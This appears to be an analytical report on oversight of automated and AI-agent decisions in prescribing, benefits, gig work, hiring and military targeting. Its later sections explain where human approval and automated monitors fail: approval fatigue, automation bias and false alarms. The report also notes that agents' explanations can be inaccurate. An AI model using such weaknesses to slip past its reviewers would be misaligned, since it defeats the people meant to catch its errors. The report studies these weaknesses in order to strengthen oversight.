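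It is also unclear whether Utah had the power to allow these pilots on its own. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So for now, Utah is the main regulator deciding whether these systems are safe enough.

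### Patients who would otherwise go without

Supporters reply that the realistic alternative to an AI is often no care. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic wrote that all but five of Utah's counties had too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and that some had none. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to patients not taking their medicine as prescribed, and says about 30% of that problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription.

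If the bus driver lives two hours from the nearest doctor and would otherwise go a month without lisinopril, a renewal without a blood pressure reading is probably better than none. The argument for AI prescribing is weaker where a nearby pharmacist could renew the prescription, and Utah has already expanded pharmacists' power to prescribe. It is also weaker for acne, since waiting for an appointment is unpleasant but seldom dangerous, although acne creams are much less risky than blood thinners. Nolla's advisor, Zaid Fadul, argues that automating simple acne cases would free dermatologists to treat melanoma, which would be a serious benefit if it happened.

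No one yet knows whether either pilot improves access. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. As long as doctors still approve every renewal, the AI can't save them much work. Doctronic had told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the service in its first year, but after seven months the pilot was still in the phase designed for the first 250.

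The state plans to measure public health outcomes in later phases. Patient satisfaction and the speed of renewal, which Doctronic must also report, won't show whether anyone would otherwise have gone without treatment. A better test would be to offer the service to a randomly chosen half of the patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, and compare how many in each half are still taking their medicine six months later and how many have been hospitalized.

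## Automated decisions about work and income

People seldom choose the software that decides whether they keep a job or a benefit, whereas patients in Utah choose whether to ask an AI for a prescription. Many people affected by the software find out about it only when the money stops. The organisation that runs it may not notice its mistakes, because a wrongly stopped payment looks like a saving in the accounts. Unlike a patient who can stop using the wrong acne cream, a person who wrongly loses wages or a benefit keeps losing money for as long as an appeal takes, and still has to pay rent.

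### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The clearest example involved older and simpler software than today's AI agents. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began letting a $47 million system called MiDAS decide by itself whether people had obtained benefits by fraud.

The state and its vendors refused to disclose the algorithms, but court records and testimony reveal part of the method, according to Bridge Michigan. People who made a mistake in a claim could be accused of fraud for choosing "I needed the money" from a multiple-choice list of explanations. Almost everyone who claims unemployment benefits needs the money, so the answer is very weak evidence of dishonesty.

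The agency also had MiDAS re-examine claims from the previous six years, which included the recession, when claims were unusually high. In many cases the penalty was 400%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, so someone accused of wrongly taking $1,000 could owe $5,000. People sued over the seizure of their wages and tax refunds (State of Michigan, 2022). Bridge Michigan reported that one woman near Detroit declared bankruptcy and that an electrician was told he owed the state $13,000.

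The number of people known to have been wrongly accused of fraud rose as Michigan rechecked its cases. *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (InsuranceNewsNet) reports that the state first confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings up to August 2015 were false. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

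Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state's auditor calculated a 92% error rate from appeals, only 8% of which upheld the fraud finding. Appeals can overstate the error rate, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. But the state also acknowledged a 93% error rate for findings that no person had reviewed.

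After an earlier federal lawsuit, the agency agreed to review old cases and reverse the wrong ones. A separate class action, which began in 2015, ended in a $20 million settlement for more than 3,000 people, an average of less than $6,700 each. A judge gave final approval after nearly nine years of litigation, according to Bridge Michigan, and the claimants expected their cheques in early 2024, about ten years after the first accusations.

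### The missing check

A person who compared each accusation with the claimant's file before the penalty took effect would have caught most of these errors. One clerk could also have discovered the problem in a few days by checking a sample of 20 cases, because if 93% of findings are wrong, about 19 of the 20 will be wrong. OMB's requirement to test AI before deployment is meant to catch this kind of failure.

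Appeals should have been a second safeguard, but Open Minds reports that in 2014 the agency failed to notify people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time. If an agency assumes that people who don't appeal accept its decisions, failures like this will lead it to conclude that its system works well.

Small samples are less useful when a system is rarely wrong, as with the first few hundred patients in Utah. The operator then needs larger samples and needs the people affected to report errors it has missed.

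### Mistakes the operator doesn't notice

Suppose a delivery platform's fraud-detection agent suspends an honest courier. Because another courier delivers the orders and the platform records the suspension as a prevented fraud, only the suspended courier knows about the mistake.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports the results of a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers. So roughly one in seven of those surveyed had lost access to work over an accusation they were later cleared of. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower, but it would have to be much lower to be acceptable.

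European data protection law already restricts decisions about work and income made without human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million because the company's software had blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. The blocks happened between 2018 and 2022 (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Uber disputes the decision and says its policies include human review (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

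More than 170 drivers joined the original complaint to the French regulator in 2020. A fine six years later may deter other companies, but it doesn't compensate a driver who lost a month's work in 2019.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted more specific rules for people who find work through apps. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies to software that makes or supports decisions about pay, assignments, accounts and similar matters. Most of its rules therefore still apply when a person confirms what the software recommends.

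Suppose the courier's phone briefly reported the wrong location, and the agent concluded that she had faked a delivery. The platform then has these duties:

1. It must have told her, by her first working day, that the system exists, which data and main parameters it uses, how much weight they carry, and what can lead to a suspension.
2. A human being must take the decision to restrict, suspend or close her account. The agent may only flag the case.
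3. She must receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension starts, and a contact person who has the authority to discuss them.
4. If she asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks.
5. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or compensate her if correction is impossible. It must also prevent a repetition, if necessary by withdrawing the system.

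The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the law protects them from dismissal for doing that job. This protection is sensible because an employee who fears for their own income is unlikely to reverse many suspensions. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

The deadlines can conflict. Read literally, the rules give the platform two weeks from the original decision to correct a mistake, but two weeks from the courier's request to reply. If the courier makes that request after ten days, the platform could reply as late as day 24, ten days after it should have corrected the mistake.

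The directive also doesn't require the platform to pay her while she waits. If she normally earns €500 a week, a two-week review costs her €1,000. She may win compensation later, but her rent may be due before it arrives.

The directive covers only platform work, so a driver employed by an ordinary haulage firm has to rely on other law, including the AI Act's postponed duties for employment systems once they apply. The directive's articles on explanation and review also exclude some self-employed people who count as business users of a platform under another EU regulation.

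### Four countries out of 27

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, counted three, without Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

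*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that don't, as it fined Germany €34 million over a late law on whistle-blowers. Unions also worry that some countries will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

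About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Most of them generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their governments put it into national law. They still have rights under data protection law, but the drivers who used those rights in the Uber case waited years for a result.

### Colorado's consequential decisions

The United States has no comparable federal law for private employers. Colorado came closest in 2024 with an act on "consequential decisions", those that materially affect a person's access to employment, education, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The act would have given companies a duty of care to prevent discrimination and required them to assess the risks of their systems.

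That act never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower one, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which starts on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The new act replaces the duty of care and the risk assessments with notices and individual rights, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The old requirements could have prevented some errors, while the new ones mostly help people after an error.

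The legislature also changed which systems the law covers. The 2024 act covered output that assisted a decision and could alter it. Now the output must "materially influence" the decision, which the law firm ZwillGen reads as actually affecting the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts software that only organises information for a person to read, provided it produces no score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the result. An agent that sorts applications by date would be exempt, but one that sorts them by suitability probably wouldn't be.

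If such a system contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe its role to the applicant in plain language, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the official summary. The applicant can then ask for two things:

- **Correction of factual errors** in the personal data. This doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) points out. Applicants can correct a wrong employment date, but can't demand that a suitability score of 42 become 80.
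- **Meaningful human review.** The law firm Lathrop GPM lists the conditions: the reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

The conditions for review are good, and Michigan's fraud findings would have met almost none of them. But employers must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the employer will usually be the first to judge what is reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company gets 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

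The start date for enforcement is also not entirely certain. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act. Six weeks later, Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the deadline, so an employer shouldn't count on a delay.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Job applicants in the US can also sue under older discrimination law. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023 against a business software company. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Two of the tools compare a résumé or application with the job posting, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters.

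In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Claims under California law could go ahead because the company has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

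On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse wider groups that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says employers switch the tools on, configure them and decide whom to reject, and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

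Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs applied to 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the disputed tools and to nearly 500 that hadn't, and they describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. This may well be a good legal defence, but it is also a strong argument for notice, because applicants can't tell from a rejection whether software had any part in it.

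The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because, according to Workday, the data it supplied contained no ages. Employers that never record age protect applicants' privacy but make age discrimination very hard to prove or rule out. Testing the tool on applications with known ages before use would avoid the problem.

### Notice, explanation, appeal and payment

A person whose income depends on an automated decision needs to know about it, understand it, challenge it and survive until the challenge succeeds. The new rules cover these needs unevenly:

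| Safeguard | Platform Work Directive | Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | By the first working day | When the system is used, and after a bad outcome |
| Explanation | Written reasons by the day a suspension starts | The system's role, within 30 days |
| Appeal | Written reply within two weeks | Human review, if commercially reasonable |
| Payment during appeal | Not required | Not required |

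**Notice** comes first because the other safeguards are useless without it, as the missed appeals in Michigan show. It also costs little to provide. But notice alone doesn't help much, because a courier who needs the work will accept whatever system the platform describes.

An explanation is useful only if it contains something the person can dispute. A courier who is told only "suspected fraud" has to guess what she is accused of. If she is told that her phone was 6 km from the restaurant when she reported the pickup, she can send a photo of the receipt. Colorado's rule could allow vague answers, because a description of a system's role may not include the reasons for a particular decision. The attorney general has to clarify this in rules due by January 2027.

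An **appeal** can reverse a mistake, and it also gives the operator information available no other way. If reviewers overturn half of an agent's suspensions, the agent probably shouldn't be suspending anyone. The directive partly reflects this by requiring platforms to fix or withdraw a system that has infringed workers' rights. A firmer baseline would set a reversal rate at which the agent automatically loses its power to act, much as Utah could return an AI prescriber to stricter review.

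Appeals help only the people who make them. Someone who is ill, doesn't speak the language well or has already found other work may never appeal. A deployer should therefore also check a random sample of decisions that nobody has appealed.

**Payment during an appeal** is the only one of these safeguards that stops the harm from growing. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this idea in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it required states to offer a hearing before cutting off welfare, because recipients might otherwise have nothing to live on. It declined to extend the requirement to disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

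Whether interim payment is worth its cost depends largely on how often the system is wrong. Let *q* be the share of suspended people who did nothing wrong, *u* the share of interim pay that the payer can never recover from the others, and *k* the harm that one missing euro does to an innocent person. Interim payment does more good than harm if:

q × k > (1 − q) × u

If the payer recovers nothing, *u* is 1. If half the suspended people are also innocent, as the Texas survey roughly suggests, *k* only has to exceed 1, as it does for anyone who faces late fees or eviction. With Michigan's error rate of 93%, *k* could be as low as 0.08. But if only 5% are innocent, *k* would have to exceed 19, which is hard to defend for every case.

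The operator of a new system doesn't know *q*, so a cautious rule would continue payments until a person has examined the file and found good evidence for stopping them. This would also give the payer a reason to hurry, because each week of delay would cost it money, whereas at present the delay costs only the person who is waiting.

The rule that income continues during a review suits benefits better than jobs. A suspended courier isn't delivering anything, so a platform could reasonably object to paying full wages. It could instead leave the courier's account open during the review, unless the suspicion concerns someone's safety. A rejected job applicant has no income to continue, so the nearest equivalent is a review before the employer fills the post.

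### Objections from employers

The US Chamber of Commerce objected to Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, calls some requirements "operationally infeasible" and complains that the state has published no estimate of their cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules in the same consultation.

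The complaint about timing is fair, since companies may not see the final rules until shortly before they take effect. The complaint about cost is only partly fair. If a haulage firm rejects 150 applicants and each asks for a 15-minute review, the firm spends 37.5 hours on reviews and probably loses most of what the agent saved. If one in ten asks, it spends less than four hours. Many requests would be expensive, but they would also be a sign that applicants found the decisions hard to understand or believe.

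Leaving out the review shifts the cost of errors to the people affected. Michigan eventually had to repay some of that cost and pay lawyers' bills as well. The Chamber itself puts meaningful human review first among the duties it would like Colorado to phase in, as the one with the greatest impact.

The other common objection is that disclosure would expose trade secrets. A vendor may have spent years on a ranking method, and a platform that publishes its fraud rules helps fraudsters avoid them. These are good reasons to keep source code and exact thresholds confidential, but not to withhold the facts of a person's own case. The courier already knows where she was that evening, and telling her what the agent recorded reveals little about how it works.

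Sometimes the method itself is at fault, as it was in Michigan, and the facts of one case aren't enough to show it. Under the Platform Work Directive, national courts must be able to order a platform to hand over relevant confidential evidence, with measures to protect it. A judge or an independent expert can then examine the method without competitors seeing it. But somebody has to go to court first, and few couriers can afford that while their account is closed. The directive therefore lets unions and similar organisations bring a case on behalf of several workers.

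## Whether human approval works as a safeguard

The frameworks rely heavily on human approval for high-stakes actions. Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies recommend it, and Utah began both of its prescribing pilots with it. But an agent that is usually right is harder to supervise than one that is usually wrong. Nearly every accusation Michigan's fraud system made without human review was wrong, so one clerk could have exposed the problem by checking a few files. When an agent is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who has just confirmed 99 good decisions has little reason to suspect the next one.

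### Approval, interruption and later review

A person can approve an agent's actions in advance, watch it work and interrupt it, or review its actions afterwards and correct what can still be corrected. If the clinic's assistant wrongly tries to double the bus driver's dose, a doctor who has to approve the change can refuse it. A doctor who is only watching has to notice the order before the pharmacy fills it. A doctor who reads the log on Friday can phone the driver, but the driver may already have taken the pills for three days.

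All three depend on time, information, competence and authority, but in different ways:

| | Approval before the action | Interruption | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to examine the case | Enough to react before the harm occurs | Soon enough to repair the harm |
| Information | The evidence itself, as well as the agent's summary | A live view or a reliable alarm | Complete logs, results and complaints |
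| Competence | Could judge the case without the agent | Can recognise abnormal behaviour | Can reconstruct what went wrong |
| Authority | Can refuse without being punished for the delay | Can stop the agent without asking anyone | Can reverse decisions and suspend the agent |

Human approval can be useless as a control if the overseer lacks competence, training, authority or time. The EU AI Act requires the first three but doesn't specify how much time overseers need per decision. This is a serious gap because organizations usually buy agents to save staff time.

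### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in an AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The advice was unaltered for half the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. The first group's diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% and the second group's 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

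No group in this trial worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits on 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Of the caseworkers, 31 worked without AI and 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%.

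Caseworkers who answered alone were right 38% of the time, and a wrong chatbot suggestion lowered accuracy on the same questions by 18 points on average. On easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% without help to about 30% with a wrong suggestion, although only four questions in this comparison were easy. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04.

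The most useful way to test whether human approval works is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 doctors and 736 decisions about skin conditions. The AI led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones, raising overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

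The results look worse for the decisions in which the AI was wrong. The paper's counts imply that there were 92 of these. In 48 of them, about half, the doctors were right before they saw the AI's answer. They kept their answer in 31 of those 48, so they ended up right about a third of the time.

Citations made the doctors much easier to mislead, though the sample was small. When they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which visual explanations also failed to remove the harm from biased advice. A short, clear justification beside each approval request may therefore make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

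Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Clinic staff could come to trust an AI assistant in the same way if it books appointments correctly for months before it starts changing doses.

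### Bias that a single case can't reveal

A radiologist can in principle spot a wrong rating by looking at the image, but discrimination in hiring may not be visible in any single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the US screen applicants for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes per job to choose three of five applicants. Two white and two non-white applicants were similarly qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable.

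Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants chose mostly that group about 90% of the time. With milder bias, the researchers found no significant difference between the participants' choices and the AI's. Even some participants who called the advice poor were strongly affected by it.

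Most participants were not professional recruiters, though those with hiring experience did no better. A more important limitation is that following the AI was not an obvious mistake, because the four main applicants were about equally good. But this also makes the result more worrying, because a careful recruiter could approve every shortlist for a sound reason and still help the AI to discriminate. Someone has to compare outcomes across hundreds of applicants to notice the discrimination, which is a job for later review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not adequately address this problem.

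### How much harm gets through

Some trials are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that AI helped pathologists correct a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% of 5,264 readings, while accuracy fell in only 0.6%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice, where doctors' notes showed no sign that the doctors had simply copied the chatbot's assessment.

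The two kinds of evidence are compatible. The trials with planted errors made the AI wrong in up to half of the cases, far more often than a clinic should tolerate. They are therefore better at measuring how well people catch errors than at predicting how many patients will be harmed. If an agent errs at rate *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the rate that gets through is:

e × (1 − c)

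If an agent makes errors in 1% of its actions and a reviewer catches one error in three, about 67 errors per 10,000 actions get through instead of 100. This helps, but it is far less protection than the word "approval" suggests. The catch rate could be even lower in practice, where errors are rarer.

### What people approve in practice

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, by default asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says that the constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% doesn't prove this by itself, since most of the requests may deserve approval. (Singapore's override rate has the same ambiguity.)

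Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks users move from approving each step to watching and intervening as they gain experience. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. The number of interruptions also does not show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments.

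Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models:

- **80%** came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- **73%** appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- **0.8%** appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude, the company's own model, made these classifications from limited context. It sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Being involved "in some way" is also much weaker than approving the action. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

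The low share of irreversible actions is good news, but nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can usually test the work and restore an older version. The share could be much higher for an agent that pays pensions. Even at 0.8%, if a company's agents took 100,000 actions a day, 800 would be irreversible.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its evidence supports the conclusion fairly well for programming. The case is weaker for medicine or payroll, as Anthropic partly recognises. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas a doctor may need as much expertise to check a treatment plan as to write it.

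### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System is an example of human approval under extreme time pressure. Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It is closer to an adviser than to an agent that acts alone. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

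In the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, and the total reached 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The first day's strikes averaged about one every 86 seconds. No single officer had to decide that fast, because many people can work in parallel and planners may have examined some targets before the war. Twenty teams working around the clock, for example, would have had about 29 minutes per target. The average doesn't prove that the checks were careless, but it can help estimate how many reviewers the military would have needed to check targets carefully.

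On the first day, two missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article hostile to the administration. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

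Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the causes remain disputed.

Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. Software can process an old image correctly and still propose a building that has since become a school. A reviewer who looks at the same image will probably agree. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to get newer or independent information, and staffing cuts make that less likely. Doctors in Utah who approve renewals without a current blood pressure reading face the same problem.

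Speed also changes how an organisation sees its reviewers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If commanders judge success by the number of targets, they will see every careful check as a delay.

The other two forms of control were also weak. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Utah, by comparison, can end its trial of AI prescription renewals at any time, for any reason.

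### Detecting failures as they happen

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes relying more on automated monitoring. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. In its proposal, software tracks the agent as it works, flags unusual behaviour, and either stops the agent or refers the matter to a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on three things:

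- **Stakes:** how serious a failure could be. Work that affects someone's health has high stakes, and summarising a document has low ones.
- **Reversibility:** payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible.
- **Affordances:** how much freedom the agent's design gives it, for example to choose its own tools, plan at length or remember earlier sessions.

An agent that explains payslips from a fixed set of documents would need little monitoring, while one that chooses its own tools and changes bank details would need a lot. Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps. The last of these could catch harm that builds up from actions that each look harmless.

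The examples are less convincing than the principle. Partnership on AI lists scheduling as a low-stakes task, but the clinic's calendar error cost the bus driver a week's pay.

Apart from its running cost, a monitor must be well calibrated, or it will overwhelm people with alarms or miss failures. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the others. It raises about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. At two minutes each, a person can check the alarms in under four hours, whereas checking all 10,000 actions would take 333 hours.

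But 11 of every 12 alarms are false, so approval fatigue may return. If the reviewer recognises only a third of the real failures, the monitor and the reviewer together stop 3 of the 10 harmful actions. Having the monitor block everything it flags would stop 9, but it would also stop about 100 good actions, some of which may be urgent payments or medicines.

For an irreversible action, the monitor also has to flag it before it takes effect. If the system then waits for a person to decide, it still relies on human approval, with software choosing which actions the person sees. Real-time detection is therefore more useful for focusing human approval than for replacing it.

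### Where approval still helps

Human approval can take considerable time. Reviewing 5,000 payroll changes a month takes 83 hours at one minute each. Reviewers also reject good decisions. In an experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers whose chatbot was 96–100% accurate answered only 76% of the questions correctly. In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right in 87.5% of the decisions, while the doctors who saw its answers were right in 82.6%. On average, both groups would have done better by always following the AI.

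This is a strong argument against having a person redo everything a reliable agent does, but a weaker one against giving that person a veto. In these experiments, participants who disagreed with the AI had to substitute their own answer, which was often wrong. A clinic can instead treat disagreement as a reason to get a second opinion, as Doctronic did when a doctor had doubts about a renewal. The main drawback is the delay, which is acceptable for most prescriptions but not in an emergency.

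Approval also works better when reviewers have fewer actions to check. A reviewer with one hour for 1,000 actions has 3.6 seconds for each. If only irreversible actions need approval, and they make up 0.8% of the total as in Anthropic's sample, the reviewer has eight requests and seven and a half minutes for each. The deployer still needs permission limits, monitoring or later review for the rest, because many reversible mistakes can add up to a lot of harm.

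The design of the approval request also matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, in which half of the cases again contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the AI's general test accuracy and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points. The traffic light came from three other AI models. If those models shared the first one's mistake, a green light could make the doctor even less likely to notice it.

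Approval is probably safer when the reviewer has a fact that the agent doesn't. A clerk who phones a pensioner about a new bank account can discover a fraud that rereading the agent's request would not reveal. The call takes several minutes, which is another reason to reserve approval for a few actions.

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) argues that organisations should reduce human oversight only after measured improvements in an agent. Organisations should measure the reviewers too. A pension provider could occasionally add a fake request with a wrong account number, with the payment itself disabled, and count how often the clerk refuses it. A clerk who refuses 19 out of 20 is a real safeguard, but if the clerk refuses only 6, the provider shouldn't use the approval step to justify putting the agent in a lower risk tier or giving it more freedom.

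## How far the published frameworks agree and developers follow them

The official documents on AI agents agree widely on principles, such as having people approve risky actions, but very little on thresholds. For example, two governments can agree that serious actions need human approval and still disagree about which actions are serious. It is harder to establish whether developers follow the advice, because most of them publish little about what they do, and a developer can accept a principle without building the safeguard.

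### Ten shared principles

The most detailed case for a consensus is the companion report on agentic risk management in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The whole document came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

The companion report starts with a list of hazards drawn from the Five Eyes guidance, a research report by China's cybersecurity standards committee, a top-ten list of risks by the security group OWASP, and academic papers. It matches each hazard with a principle that would reduce it, then looks for support in two kinds of source. Laws, standards and official guidance indicate what authorities want, while research and company documents indicate what developers build. If several sources independently recommended or built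 the same thing, the report counts this as a sign of convergence.

They arrived at ten principles:

| Principle | What it would mean for the clinic's assistant | State of agreement and practice, according to the companion report |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can open only the records its current task needs | Among the clearest areas of agreement |
| Traceable identity | A pharmacy can tell which agent sent an order, and for whom | Strong; cloud companies already sell it |
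| Auditability | Staff can reconstruct every step afterwards | Strong |
| Validated deployment | The clinic tests it before release and after changes | Fewer established methods |
| Adversarial resilience | It withstands instructions hidden in an email | Fewer established methods |
| Multi-agent stability | An error by the booking agent doesn't spread to a prescribing agent | Among the newest principles |
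| Runtime assurance | Separate software checks that it still behaves as it did in tests | Emerging |
| Interruptibility | Staff can stop it and reverse what it did | Wide agreement; methods still developing |
| Legibility | A doctor can understand why it proposed a dose | Well-established requirement, but an agent's explanations can be inaccurate |
| Human oversight | A doctor decides at set points | Wide agreement, but approving every action is "already showing strain" |

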